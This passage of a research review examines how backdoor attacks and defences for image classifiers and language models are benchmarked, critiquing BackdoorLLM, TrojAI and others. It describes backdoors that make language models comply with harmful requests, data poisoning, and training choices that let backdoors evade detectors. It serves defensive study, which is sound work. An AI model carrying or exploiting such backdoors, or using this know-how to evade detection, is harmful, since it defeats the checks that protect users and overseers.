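Using an attack's original settings can make newer models look more resistant than they are. BadEdit's inventors tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and their settings include which layers to edit. With these settings, Li and colleagues got an ASR of 99.5% for GPT-2 on film reviews and 60.7% for Llama-3-8B. They conclude that larger models resist the attack better. That may be true, but an attacker targeting Llama-3-8B would first look for the right layers to edit in that model. The experiment does not separate the model's resistance from the effect of poorly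 suited settings.

Li and colleagues tested defences in far fewer settings than attacks. They tested seven defences, but only against the five data-poisoning attacks, because they found no public code for defences against the others. The main results come from one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and two target behaviours, in which the trigger makes the model either refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one (jailbreaking). The best defence, CleanGen, brought the average ASR down to 0.09% for refusal but only to 42% for jailbreaking.

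The table with these results seems to contain a mistake. It gives the average ASR for jailbreaking without any defence as 96.14%, but an earlier table gives 84.24% for the same model and attacks. All five values behind the 96.14% are identical to the earlier table's values for a different task, sentiment misclassification, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. This would also explain why Li and colleagues write that some defences raised the ASR for jailbreaking, which is true only relative to the 84.24% baseline.

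The mistake changes the conclusion about five of the six defences in the table. Against a baseline of 96%, they lower the ASR by 10 to 13 percentage points, which is a modest success, but against a baseline of 84% they change it by at most 1.5 points, which is practically nothing. An author who reused the table's baseline instead of running her own would repeat the error in her paper.

BackdoorLLM evaluates defences, although it reports few defence results for models other than Llama-2-7B-Chat. Hughes and colleagues write that neither BackdoorLLM nor PoisonForge, another benchmark from 2026, evaluates defences, but they are wrong about BackdoorLLM.

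### What the benchmarks leave out, and how they age

Every benchmark covers what its makers thought important and had the resources to test. TrojAI left out methods that search training data for poisoned examples, and it left out architectural backdoors. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can easily compare a network's structure with the published design, whereas a backdoor in the weights stays hidden. This is reasonable for standard architectures, but a buyer whose supplier has designed a new one has no published design to compare it with.

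TrojAI also covered different kinds of model unevenly, which the total of 19,264 models doesn't show. The 360 PDF malware detectors take up 61 megabytes together, while the 23 models in the contest on repairing language models take up 193 gigabytes. Large language models make up 1% of the models in the collection and a quarter of its storage. Reese and colleagues list speech models, reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than about seven billion parameters among the areas that the programme covered only partly or not at all. By late 2026, these areas included most of the systems that people were using.

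BackdoorBench covers only image classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and the images in its four datasets are at most 64 pixels wide. In the journal version of August 2025, Wu, Chen and colleagues increased the number of attacks to 20 and defences to 32, but the number of evaluated pairs has stayed at 11,492 since January 2024. They seem to have added the newer methods to the code library without running the full set of comparisons on them, so the library's size is a poor guide to how current the leaderboard is.

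In the NeurIPS version of BackdoorLLM, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) promise to keep adding new attacks and defences. But most of their defence results come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was released in July 2023. A defence that repairs that model may not repair one from 2026.

Software changes can also prevent comparisons between rounds of the same benchmark. The TrojAI organisers wanted to measure how much detectors had improved by running those from earlier rounds on the models of September 2022. The older detectors could not load the newer models because PyTorch, the software library used for both, had changed, so the organisers had to give up the comparison.

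The organisers responded to these problems mainly by making new rounds. A new round can introduce triggers that no team has prepared for, correct faults in an earlier round and cover a new kind of model. But new rounds are expensive and need continued funding, and TrojAI has now ended. Even while it ran, fewer outsiders took part than Reese and colleagues had hoped. In their final report, the leaderboard for the contest on repairing language models lists seven entries, one of which is the organisers' own example program.

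## How much does a defence's score change when only the test set changes?

When researchers run the same defence, with the same code and settings, on more than one test set, its score may barely change or may fall sharply, and two defences can swap ranks. Experiments that change only one property, such as the architecture, reveal more about the cause than those that replace the data, the models and the kind of backdoor all at once.

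### Removal defences on three image datasets

Besides surveying the literature, Abad and colleagues ran published defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used four architectures, five attacks and four poisoning rates, and also ran the defences with no poisoning. They give the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others, probably because I-BAU and BAN share a row in the table of defences. Three of the 16 classify a whole model as backdoored or clean. For the other 13, they report clean accuracy and ASR after the defence is applied.

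NAD and Metasift had opposite results on the two harder datasets. NAD repairs a finished model by fine-tuning it on a few clean examples, with a second model as a teacher. Metasift works before training and tries to pick out a clean subset of a poisoned dataset. These are their averages over attacks and architectures:

| Defence and poisoning rate | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, ASR |
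| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAD, no poisoning | 68.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| NAD, 5% | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Metasift, no poisoning | 12.6% | 0.4% | 70.9% | 0.1% |
| Metasift, 5% | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

Without poisoning or a defence, models average about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, NAD preserves most of this accuracy, while Metasift ruins the models. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift preserves accuracy and almost eliminates the backdoors, while NAD's models classify only one image in a thousand correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A paper comparing the two defences would therefore recommend NAD if it tested on CIFAR-100 and Metasift if it tested on ImageNet-1K.

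The averages for the two datasets do not cover the same attacks. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly work on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so Abad and colleagues left them out there. But the reversal in clean accuracy is just as large in the rows without poisoning, so the choice of attacks cannot explain it. It must come from the dataset or from something that changes with it, such as the number of classes, the image size or how the models were trained.

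NAD's ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K is not evidence about backdoors, because it appears even in models that never had one. The likely reason is that a ruined model predicts the same class for every image, so its measured ASR is 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. An average of 50% would then mean that half of the ruined models predicted the target class. Reback, which also has a clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, has an ASR of 62.5% without any poisoning, so that figure is not evidence about backdoors either.

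All these runs used the default settings in each defence's official code. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair and realistic option, but they acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Someone who knew NAD well might have got it to work on ImageNet-1K. The results therefore apply to each defence with its default settings. They are still useful to someone with a new dataset, who often has no better settings to use.

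They also write that the drop in performance on harder tests "contradicts published claims", which goes too far. Most papers rely on CIFAR-10, which the re-run did not include, and a defence can do well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet-1K without either result being wrong. The re-run does show that a good score on one dataset need not carry over to another.

### Changing the architecture, the poisoning rate or the task

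The architecture can matter as much as the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the defence Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to about 7% in DenseNet-121, a conventional image-recognition network, but only to about 51% in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

Some of the variation between architectures exists before anyone applies a defence. Without a defence, the Blended attack on CIFAR-100 has an average ASR of 37% in VGG-19 and 99% in ViT-B/16, so a low ASR after a defence is much stronger evidence that the defence worked in ViT-B/16.

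The poisoning rate affects some defences much more than others. When Abad and colleagues raised it from 5% to 20% on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate under the defence PDB hardly changed, going from 22% to 21%. Under Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual training examples, it rose from 80% to 95%. Under a third defence, ABL, clean accuracy fell from 53% to 18%.

Comparisons between poisoning rates of 1% and 5% are less reliable. Narcissus is a clean-label attack and cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at higher rates leave it out. NAD's average ASR may have fallen from 33% at the 1% rate to 21% at the 5% rate only because the second average is missing this difficult attack, so the drop doesn't establish that NAD works better against heavier poisoning.

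A cleaner example comes from language models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, who are not the team behind BackdoorLLM, tested a defence called Obliviate. It tries to neutralise backdoors that an attacker planted during pretraining, and it does so while the user fine-tunes the model for a task. All the models were RoBERTa-base, with backdoors from one of two attacks, POR and NeuBA. The fine-tuning used adapters or LoRA, two techniques that train a small number of added weights and leave the original ones alone. Without the defence, the ASR was at least 99.7% in every case. With it, the ASR was:

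| Attack and fine-tuning technique | SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | AG News (topics of news articles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POR, adapter | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| POR, LoRA | 10.3% | 100.0% |
| NeuBA, adapter | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| NeuBA, LoRA | 79.1% | 41.4% |

Within each row, only the task and its data differ. The defence does much better on SST-2 than on AG News against POR, but better on AG News against NeuBA. Neither dataset is easier against both attacks, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not make scores on the two comparable.

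In the same study, Li and colleagues repeated an experiment on removing a backdoor by further training. The backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests when a long quotation in the style of Shakespeare precedes them. In the paper that introduced it, the conclusion that such backdoors resist retraining was based on tests of one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues retrained other models on 50 examples of refusals. The ASR fell from 56% to 6% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but rose from 82% to 88% in a Llama model with 3 billion. The rise amounts to three of the 50 test prompts and could be chance. The fall in the Qwen model is much too large to be chance, so the original conclusion does not hold for every model.

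### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Abad and colleagues also ran BadNets ten times at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them.

A moderate difference in ASR between two test sets may therefore be chance, unless the runs were repeated on both. The reversal between NAD and Metasift is too large to explain this way, and it is clearest in clean accuracy, which is more stable than ASR. The ten runs do not show how much ASR varies in other settings. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, for example, only 250 images carry the trigger, and ASR may depend more on which images these are than it would at 5%.

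### A consistency score and its flaw

To compare how much each defence's ASR depends on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduced the *Mean Absolute Difference Score* (MADS). They take one experiment, meaning one combination of attack, architecture and poisoning rate, and run the defence on every dataset. For experiment e and n datasets, the average ASR is

μ(e) = [ASR(e, 1) + … + ASR(e, n)] / n

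and the average distance from it is

d(e) = [|ASR(e, 1) − μ(e)| + … + |ASR(e, n) − μ(e)|] / n.

MADS is the average of d(e) over all experiments. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 35%, the distances from it are 30, 15 and 45 points, and their average is 30 points. This defence is very inconsistent, since the highest possible average distance with three datasets is about 44 points (two results of 0% and one of 100%).

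MADS doesn't measure whether a defence lowers the ASR or whether the models still work. A defence that breaks every model, so that the ASR is 0% on all three datasets, gets a perfect score of zero, and so does one that does nothing and leaves the ASR at 95% on all three. A useful defence that keeps the models working and leaves ASRs of 1%, 2% and 12% gets a worse score of 4.7 points.

The three defences with scores closest to zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU left models with a clean accuracy of 1% to 2%, and PDB has no results because it did not finish within the ten-hour limit. Abad and colleagues point out these failures and write that Trap and Replace also reduced clean accuracy to near zero, but their averages for it are between 12% and 15%, still far below the 69% of undefended models.

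TrojAI's organisers had a better way to handle damaged models in their repair contests. As Reese and colleagues explain, they calculated a score called *fidelity*:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

If a defence lowers the ASR from 90% to 0% but clean accuracy falls from 70% to 0.1%, the first factor is 1 and the second is about 0.001, so fidelity is also about 0.001. Comparing fidelity across datasets would reveal both the defence that ruins clean accuracy and the one that has no effect.

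### Detectors and the intensity of training

Abad and colleagues also tested three detectors that classify whole models, counting how many of ten poisoned models each detector identified. The detectors generally found the BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors and missed those from Narcissus. With only ten models, each one accounts for ten percentage points of the detection rate.

Yan and colleagues presented a more informative experiment in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They took three detectors that work well on a public benchmark and tested them on models trained on poisoned data at different intensities. Two, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, and the third is a classifier that analyses model weights.

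They first confirmed that the detectors worked on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's January 2022 round. PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and the weight-analysis classifier each found 69%. PICCOLO also correctly identified 96% of the clean models, DBS 83% and the weight-analysis classifier all of them.

They then trained their own models on two datasets with three kinds of trigger. With three detectors, this gave 18 settings, and in each one they compared ordinary training with a gentler and a more forceful version. Both versions made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 settings. In the most extreme case, on a hate speech dataset, the weight-analysis classifier went from detecting 100% of the backdoored models to none.

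The dataset, architecture and trigger stay the same in these comparisons, so the change in score must come from the training. Yan and colleagues changed several training settings together, so their experiment cannot show which ones were responsible. Whichever they were, a test set in which every model learned its backdoor with about the same intensity can make a detector look much more reliable than it is.

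The failures after gentle and forceful training have different causes. In the example that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss L at the planted trigger was about 5.0 after gentle training, compared with about 0.6 after ordinary training. Trigger inversion looks for strings with a low loss, so it can land on the real trigger without identifying it. Forceful training makes the model react only to the exact trigger, so near matches don't guide the search towards it. It also moves the weights far from those of the models used to train the weight-analysis classifier, which would explain why the classifier does so badly.

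Even when backdoored models were trained on SST-2 in the ordinary way, PICCOLO found almost none of them, though it scored 81% on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers. Both tests involve sentiment classification, but the reviews, triggers, architectures and training all differ, so these two results aren't enough to explain why PICCOLO did worse on SST-2.

TrojAI's round of 420 models also seemed fairly varied, with nine combinations of task and architecture and 197 different trigger phrases, but the benchmark was still too uniform in another respect.

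Yan and colleagues used only one small language model and did not cover text generation. In their own settings, they report only the share of backdoored models that each detector found. The detectors' false positive rates could also have risen or fallen. They suggest training weight-analysis classifiers on models with a range of training intensities, which is sensible, but they did not test this.

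### TrojAI's detectors on other rounds

TrojAI's organisers kept the detectors that teams submitted, so they could test them on models from other rounds. Reese and colleagues took three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two.

They measured the results by *cross-entropy*, which penalises a detector for giving the correct verdict a low probability, most severely when the detector is confident and wrong. Lower scores are better. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69, and the organisers' target in the early rounds was half that.

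Detectors did not work well on models from later rounds. The August 2020 detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team did well on that round's models, poorly on December's (though slightly better than most), and poorly on February's. The December detectors from a team at the chip designer ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. None of the leading teams' December detectors worked well on the February models.

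Detectors did better on models from earlier rounds. Some of the Purdue and Rutgers detectors from February 2021 did well on the models of August 2020 and reasonably well on those of December. Reese and colleagues see this as a sign that the detectors were becoming more general. That may be true, but by February the team had access to the training models of both earlier rounds and could have used them to develop its detectors. A buyer also needs a detector to work on models made later, which these results don't test.

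Cross-entropy may also exaggerate how badly a detector transfers. A detector can rank backdoored models above clean ones and still get a poor score because its probabilities are too high or too low for the new models. In a later round, one team improved its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC barely changed, from 0.959 to 0.966. ROC-AUC results for the three image rounds would show how much of the loss came from poorly calibrated probabilities.

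The organisers introduced new types of model in each round and changed many properties at once. The cross-round test shows that detectors depended on the round their developers had built them for, but it doesn't show which of that round's properties they depended on.

### Which properties of the models mattered

The organisers tried to answer that question in a separate analysis in the same report. For each successful detector, they trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then calculated each property's average contribution to the prediction and expressed it as a shift in the detector's accuracy.

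Architecture had little effect in most rounds. In the February 2021 round, it changed accuracy by about half a percentage point, and the background images in the training data changed accuracy by about one point. The share of images with the trigger changed it by more than eight points, the number of classes by about five, and the number of passes through the training data by four to five. Reese and colleagues found that architecture made a difference of at most two points in five other rounds on images and text.

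A detector still won't necessarily work on every architecture. The analysis compares models within a round, and teams usually had training models from that same round. Detectors also had more trouble with newer architectures. In the image round of September 2022, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of models with the older ResNet-50 architecture, but only 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNets. In the question-answering round of August 2023, detectors correctly classified 94% of MobileBERT models and 74% of TinyRoBERTa models.

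Training characteristics mattered more often, but not always in the same direction. The number of passes through the data is a good example:

| Round | Fewer passes | Detector accuracy | More passes | Detector accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | Under 94 | 89% | 94 or more | 81% |
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | Under 26 | 84% | 26 or more | 97% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Under 4 | 94% | 4 or more | 75% |
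| Object detection, February 2023 | Under 51 | 82% | 51 or more | 76% |

In three of the four rounds, longer training seems to make detection harder. The exception is based on 75 verdicts by 25 detectors, or about three models, so it may be due to chance. However, in February 2021 Reese and colleagues also found that models needing fewer passes were harder to judge.

The largest differences came from particular triggers. In the January 2022 round, detectors classified about 86% of models correctly when a certain type of phrase trigger was absent and about 32% when it was present. The gap is large, though this comparison again involves few models, roughly 17. Yan and colleagues took their benchmark models from this round, although they used only the sentiment classifiers. In September 2022, detectors did more than 20% worse on backdoored models that had no filter trigger, such as a tint over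 the whole picture. Testing mainly on filter triggers that year would therefore have made a defence look better than it was.

These results are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because the organisers did not vary one property while holding the others constant, and properties such as clean accuracy and the number of passes depend on each other. Detectors might also have reacted to differences in training instead of to the backdoors. The decision trees reproduced the detectors' successes and failures with F1-scores (a measure of accuracy) of about 95% to 98%, but the organisers seem to have calculated these partly on the trees' training data, which makes high scores easier to get.

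Another team in the programme used software that looks for causal relationships in data and reached a partly different conclusion. In both the February and April 2021 rounds, the team found a possible link between detection and *adversarial training*, in which a model also learns from inputs altered to fool it. The decision trees had shown no noticeable effect of the adversarial training method in the April round. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the causal analysis considered only backdoored models and focused on the best submission. However, the results of a round with several hundred models can support more than one explanation of what makes a backdoor hard to find.

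### Backdoors that often fail

Test sets usually contain only backdoors that work nearly every time. An attacker may accept a less reliable one, for instance if many people use the model and a few successes are enough. Such a backdoor can require fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces.

Reese and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the test set, using models that the organisers had trained but excluded from the official rounds because the backdoors were too weak. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger to be included. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The organisers ran all the detectors submitted by March 2024 on these models and the round's original clean ones. ROC-AUC fell slightly for most detectors, with a median loss of less than 0.05.

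The result was different for the text-generation round of April 2024. A model qualified for that round only if every trigger in it had an ASR above 95%. The organisers found 12 models in which all the triggers were below that threshold, and ran each team's best detector on them. The four detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC in the official round had widely varying scores on these models, and the worst was close to chance.

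This contrast is surprising because the 95% limit is so high. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would count as weak in the second experiment but would easily have qualified for the first. The detectors for large language models may have been more sensitive to backdoor strength, or some of the perfect scores on the 12 official test models may have been partly due to luck.

The new scores are also imprecise. If the comparison involved 12 backdoored models and six clean ones, random guessing would give an ROC-AUC between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of cases. A fall from 1 to around 0.5 is still hard to attribute to chance alone, but the differences between the four detectors may be due to chance.

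Both experiments come close to changing only one factor, because the organisers had made the weak and strong backdoors for the same rounds. But the weak backdoors came from planting that had partly failed, and whatever caused the failure may have affected the models in other ways. Training a new set of models with a deliberately lower ASR would settle this, but it would take a lot of compute.

### A detector that looks for changes in refusals

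BEAT detects triggered inputs to a language model without access to the model's weights. It joins each incoming input to a probe, which is a harmful request the model would normally refuse, and measures how much the model's answers change. They should change a lot if the input contains a trigger that switches off refusals. In the original paper, BEAT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.996 on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

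Li and colleagues tested BEAT on a different kind of backdoor, EmbedX, which makes a model misclassify text. Across six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.93, and three of the six results were near or below chance. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs, BEAT caught at most 2% of the triggered ones, compared with 100% in the original paper.

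They conclude that BEAT failed because it looks for changes in refusals, and EmbedX does not affect refusals. This is plausible, but the models had changed as well as the kind of backdoor. The new models were smaller, and they were base models, without the additional training that teaches a model to refuse.

A second test in the same study shows that the kind of backdoor cannot be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used the Shakespearean backdoor, which does switch off refusals, as do the backdoors BEAT was designed to catch. BEAT produced a usable ranking in only one of five models, the instruction-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters, and even there it caught only 2% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%.

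In the base version of the same Llama model, the ROC-AUC was 0.04, meaning that BEAT gave the triggered input a lower score than the clean one in 96% of pairs. Reversing its verdicts would have made it an excellent detector for that model. According to Li and colleagues, the base model hardly refuses anything, and clean inputs then change its answers to the probe more than triggered ones do. A user would have to know this before applying BEAT.

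The two Llama models have the same size and architecture, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of training a model to refuse. That training made a large difference to BEAT's ranking, but BEAT still fell far short of its published performance. The remaining gap could come from model size or from a difference in how Li and colleagues ran BEAT. To rule out the second possibility, they would have needed to reproduce the original result on one of the larger models, but none of their 11 tests used a model of that size.

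## Can a detector score well by recognising how the test set was made?

If clean and backdoored items differ in anything besides the backdoor, a detector can use that other difference to tell them apart. Such a difference is a *construction artefact*, and a detector that relies on one is taking a shortcut. It may score well on its own test set and fail on a set made another way. The detector's author may not notice, because a high score doesn't show which difference the detector used.

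### A detector that measures training time

Suppose the researcher with twenty film-review models stops training each backdoored model when its ASR reaches 95%, which takes about ten passes through the data. The clean models have no ASR to wait for, so she stops them after three passes, when their accuracy levels off. All twenty started from the same pretrained model, and one number expresses how far each has moved from it:

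d = √[(w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)² + …]

Here v₁ is the first weight before fine-tuning, w₁ is the same weight afterwards, and so on for every weight in the model. If only two weights changed, by 0.3 and −0.4, d would be 0.5. Longer training usually moves the weights further. Suppose d is between 1.7 and 2.3 for her clean models and between 3.0 and 4.1 for the backdoored ones. A detector that flags every model with d above 2.6 would then classify them all correctly without using any information about triggers.

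If the backdoor itself hardly affects d, the same detector would get these results on three test sets:

| Passes, clean models | Passes, backdoored models | True positive rate | False positive rate | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | About 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Liu and Zhang (2026) found a similar shortcut in their own work on *TokenScanner*. Their detector looks for backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that people share online to give an image generator a new style or subject. It measures how strongly the adapter responds to each token in the generator's vocabulary, because a trigger that recurs in the training prompts tends to produce an unusually strong response.

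Liu and Zhang tried several ways of turning these responses into a score for the whole adapter. The strongest single response and the average of the five strongest both caught every backdoor from an attack called VillanDiffusion. But the VillanDiffusion adapters had much more training data than the clean adapters, and more data raises both scores. They therefore chose a third score, the sum of the five strongest responses divided by the sum of the twenty strongest, which depends less on the amount of data. It caught only 80% of the VillanDiffusion backdoors. The first two scores may have caught some of the other 20% because of the extra training data rather than the backdoor.

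### Artefacts in TrojAI's models

Backdoors are easier to find by weight analysis in fine-tuned models because a detector can subtract the original weights and inspect only what changed. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI's organisers therefore trained models from scratch where they could, but had to use public pretrained models as the starting point for object detectors and large language models. In the question-answering round of August 2023, one weight-analysis detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.97 with a reference model subtracted and 0.90 without.

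Defenders may realistically have this advantage, since people who download a fine-tuned model often know which public model it came from. But the higher score applies only to defenders who have the original model.

The text-generation round of April 2024 had a more obvious artefact. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which had appeared many times in the model's poisoning data and seldom in its earlier training. When the organisers gave the model the word "mercury", it always continued with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could therefore try single words and look for continuations to which the model assigned far too high a probability. Reese and colleagues write that this behaviour made the backdoors very easy to detect. It may have helped the four teams that reached a perfect ROC-AUC in that round, though the report does not describe how their detectors found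 the backdoors.

A detector that uses this clue could still catch an attacker who repeats one fixed phrase, but it may fail against an attacker who varies the wording. For a later set of models, the organisers replaced the fixed responses with varied ones written by another language model, though each trigger was still a fixed word or phrase.

Detectors kept flagging clean models that were poorly trained and made many mistakes, even with TrojAI's accuracy requirements, and teams had to write filters to remove these false positives. The organisers also used adversarial training, because a small patch can fool a trained model that has no backdoor, and from the model's outputs that patch looks the same as a trigger.

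The models that detectors examine can also learn shortcuts. In February and March 2024, TrojAI held two rounds on models that recognise traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. For the second round, the organisers randomised the addresses in every data packet so that the models would not overfit to them. A model that recognised botnets by their addresses would have had a serious weakness even if no attacker had planted a backdoor.

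### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Researchers call such a weakness a *natural trojan* or natural backdoor when an attacker could exploit it like a planted one. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) describes an early case, in which a trigger-inversion method called ABS found natural trojans in a network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images.

For example, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that they downloaded a clean image-recognition model and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made it label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak.

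Liu and colleagues found the same problem in TrojAI's image round of August 2020. One clean model had to distinguish two traffic signs that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The detector ABS found a pattern like one of the symbols, which turned one sign into the other, and reported a backdoor. They estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

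The number of false alarms also depended on the size of the triggers that ABS searched for. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so ABS had to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels to be able to find them all. At that setting, it wrongly flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models, or more than 72%. ABS would probably have raised fewer false alarms on a set with smaller triggers or less similar classes.

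EX-RAY is designed to filter out these false alarms. When ABS finds a trigger that turns class A into class B, EX-RAY compares the internal features changed by the trigger with those that normally distinguish A from B. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

Whether these were false positives is debatable. Liu and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are inevitable, that a model's maker should not be blamed for them, and that users can keep such a model if they take precautions. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) instead describes natural backdoors as just as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can construct a trigger for a clean model without tampering with it. By that standard, a detector is right to flag the hummingbird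 model.

The two positions suit different users. A buyer who suspects her supplier of sabotage needs to know whether somebody planted a backdoor, while an operator who worries about people holding patches up to a camera needs to know whether any small patch can fool the model. Since "clean" means only that nobody planted a backdoor, the false positive rate measures what matters to the buyer, but it can count a correct warning to the operator as an error.

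Reese and colleagues also looked for natural trojans by listing the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the others, though not in every round. In the sentiment round of March 2021, half of the 36 models on the list were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. Those reviews may have produced weaknesses, or they may have been unlike the data the detectors' developers had focused on.

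The TrojAI organisers' list for the August 2020 round included only 2 of 72 clean models (3%), but this figure is not comparable with Liu and colleagues' 40%. The organisers counted models that misled most of the best detectors, whereas Liu and colleagues estimated how many models had triggers that looked planted. The two teams also used different groups of models from the round.

The organisers then tried to create natural triggers by optimising patches to make each model in the September 2022 image round misread a traffic sign. Some patches for backdoored models reproduced the planted trigger. Excluding those patches, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and small patches on the sign worked less reliably than planted triggers, which had an attack success rate of almost 100%. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the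 programme's scores.

That conclusion is safe only for the round they tested. Only one of its 108 clean models had been misjudged by at least half of the best detectors, so it was among the rounds where natural trojans were least likely to matter. The March 2021 round, where 36 of 252 clean models were misjudged that widely, would have been a harder test, although patches do not carry over directly to text.

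### Thresholds that select the easier backdoors

Test sets can reasonably exclude backdoors that rarely work. If a trigger works only 2% of the time, a detector that passes the model as clean has hardly made a mistake. But requiring a high success rate can also remove the backdoors that are hardest to find.

Suppose someone plants 100 backdoors and keeps only the 60 with an attack success rate above 95%. A detector finds 54 of these 60 and would have found 16 of the 40 rejected ones. Its published true positive rate is 90%, but its rate over all 100 backdoors would be 70%.

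TrojAI's text-generation round had a 95% threshold, and some detectors that were perfect on the official models did much worse on weaker backdoors. A separate experiment by Reese and colleagues suggests one possible reason. Using 40 models made for that round, including some that had not qualified, they trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to judge whether the backdoor was active.

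The organisers planted the backdoors in two ways, with the target response either immediately after the trigger in the training text or anywhere later. The best probe for each backdoor averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the response came immediately and 0.865 when it could come later.

Probes also did better on backdoors with a higher ASR, with a correlation of 0.82. But the correlation was only 0.48 among backdoors with immediate responses and −0.20 among the rest, so most of the apparent effect of ASR came from where the response was placed. Placement correlated with the probes' success at 0.94, and for both this correlation and the 0.82 to hold, placement and ASR must correlate with each other at 0.58 or more. An ASR threshold of 95% would therefore have favoured backdoors with immediate responses, which were the easiest for the probes to detect. Detection is much easier for a probe that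 has learned from examples of the trigger than for a TrojAI detector, so the effect on the official scores may have been different.

Requiring backdoored models to reach a minimum attack success rate (ASR) can create a construction artefact. The organisers trained these models for 1 to 16 passes through the data. If longer training makes a backdoor more reliable, the backdoored models that qualify will on average have trained for longer. Clean models don't have to meet the threshold, so the two groups can end up with different training times even if they began with the same mix of settings. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping a clean model with the same settings for each backdoored model that qualifies.

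### Matched controls and TokenScanner

Such pairs are matched controls, which rule out differences in the training recipe as the explanation for a detector's score. The match has to be close. If the researcher with the film reviews leaves out the poisoned examples, her clean models train on slightly fewer examples, so it is better to replace the poisoned examples with clean ones.

Liu and Zhang made all 840 backdoored adapters in their main test, 120 for each of seven attack settings, and downloaded the 840 clean ones from public sites. TokenScanner flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the clean ones. Liu and Zhang needed controls because TokenScanner might have been recognising adapters made in their laboratory rather than detecting backdoors.

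To check whether TokenScanner was responding to the attackers' configurations, they trained 120 clean adapters for each attack setting where this was possible, using the attacker's configuration but not the backdoor objective. With the thresholds from the main test, TokenScanner flagged none of these adapters. If it had been responding to the configurations, it should have flagged many of them.

Liu and Zhang had set the thresholds so that about 10% of clean reference adapters, most of them public, would exceed them. If the way an adapter was made did not affect its score, about 12 in every 120 controls should have exceeded them too, but none did. The configuration therefore seems to lower the scores of clean adapters, so it can't explain why TokenScanner flagged so many backdoored ones.

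The controls cover six of the seven settings. The exception, PoisonLoRA-TI, edits the weights of an existing adapter directly, so there is no training run to repeat without the backdoor. TokenScanner caught all 120 of these backdoors, but it may have done so partly by detecting the editing. An adapter with a harmless association edited in by the same method could serve as a control.

Many ordinary adapters have an activation word that switches on the advertised style, and TokenScanner can respond strongly to these harmless words. Liu and Zhang also built a version that checks individual prompts. For two kinds of backdoor tested with activation words in the clean prompts, it caught only 69% and 76% of the triggered prompts, compared with at least 94% in each of the other 13 attack settings.

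### Controls for the trigger itself

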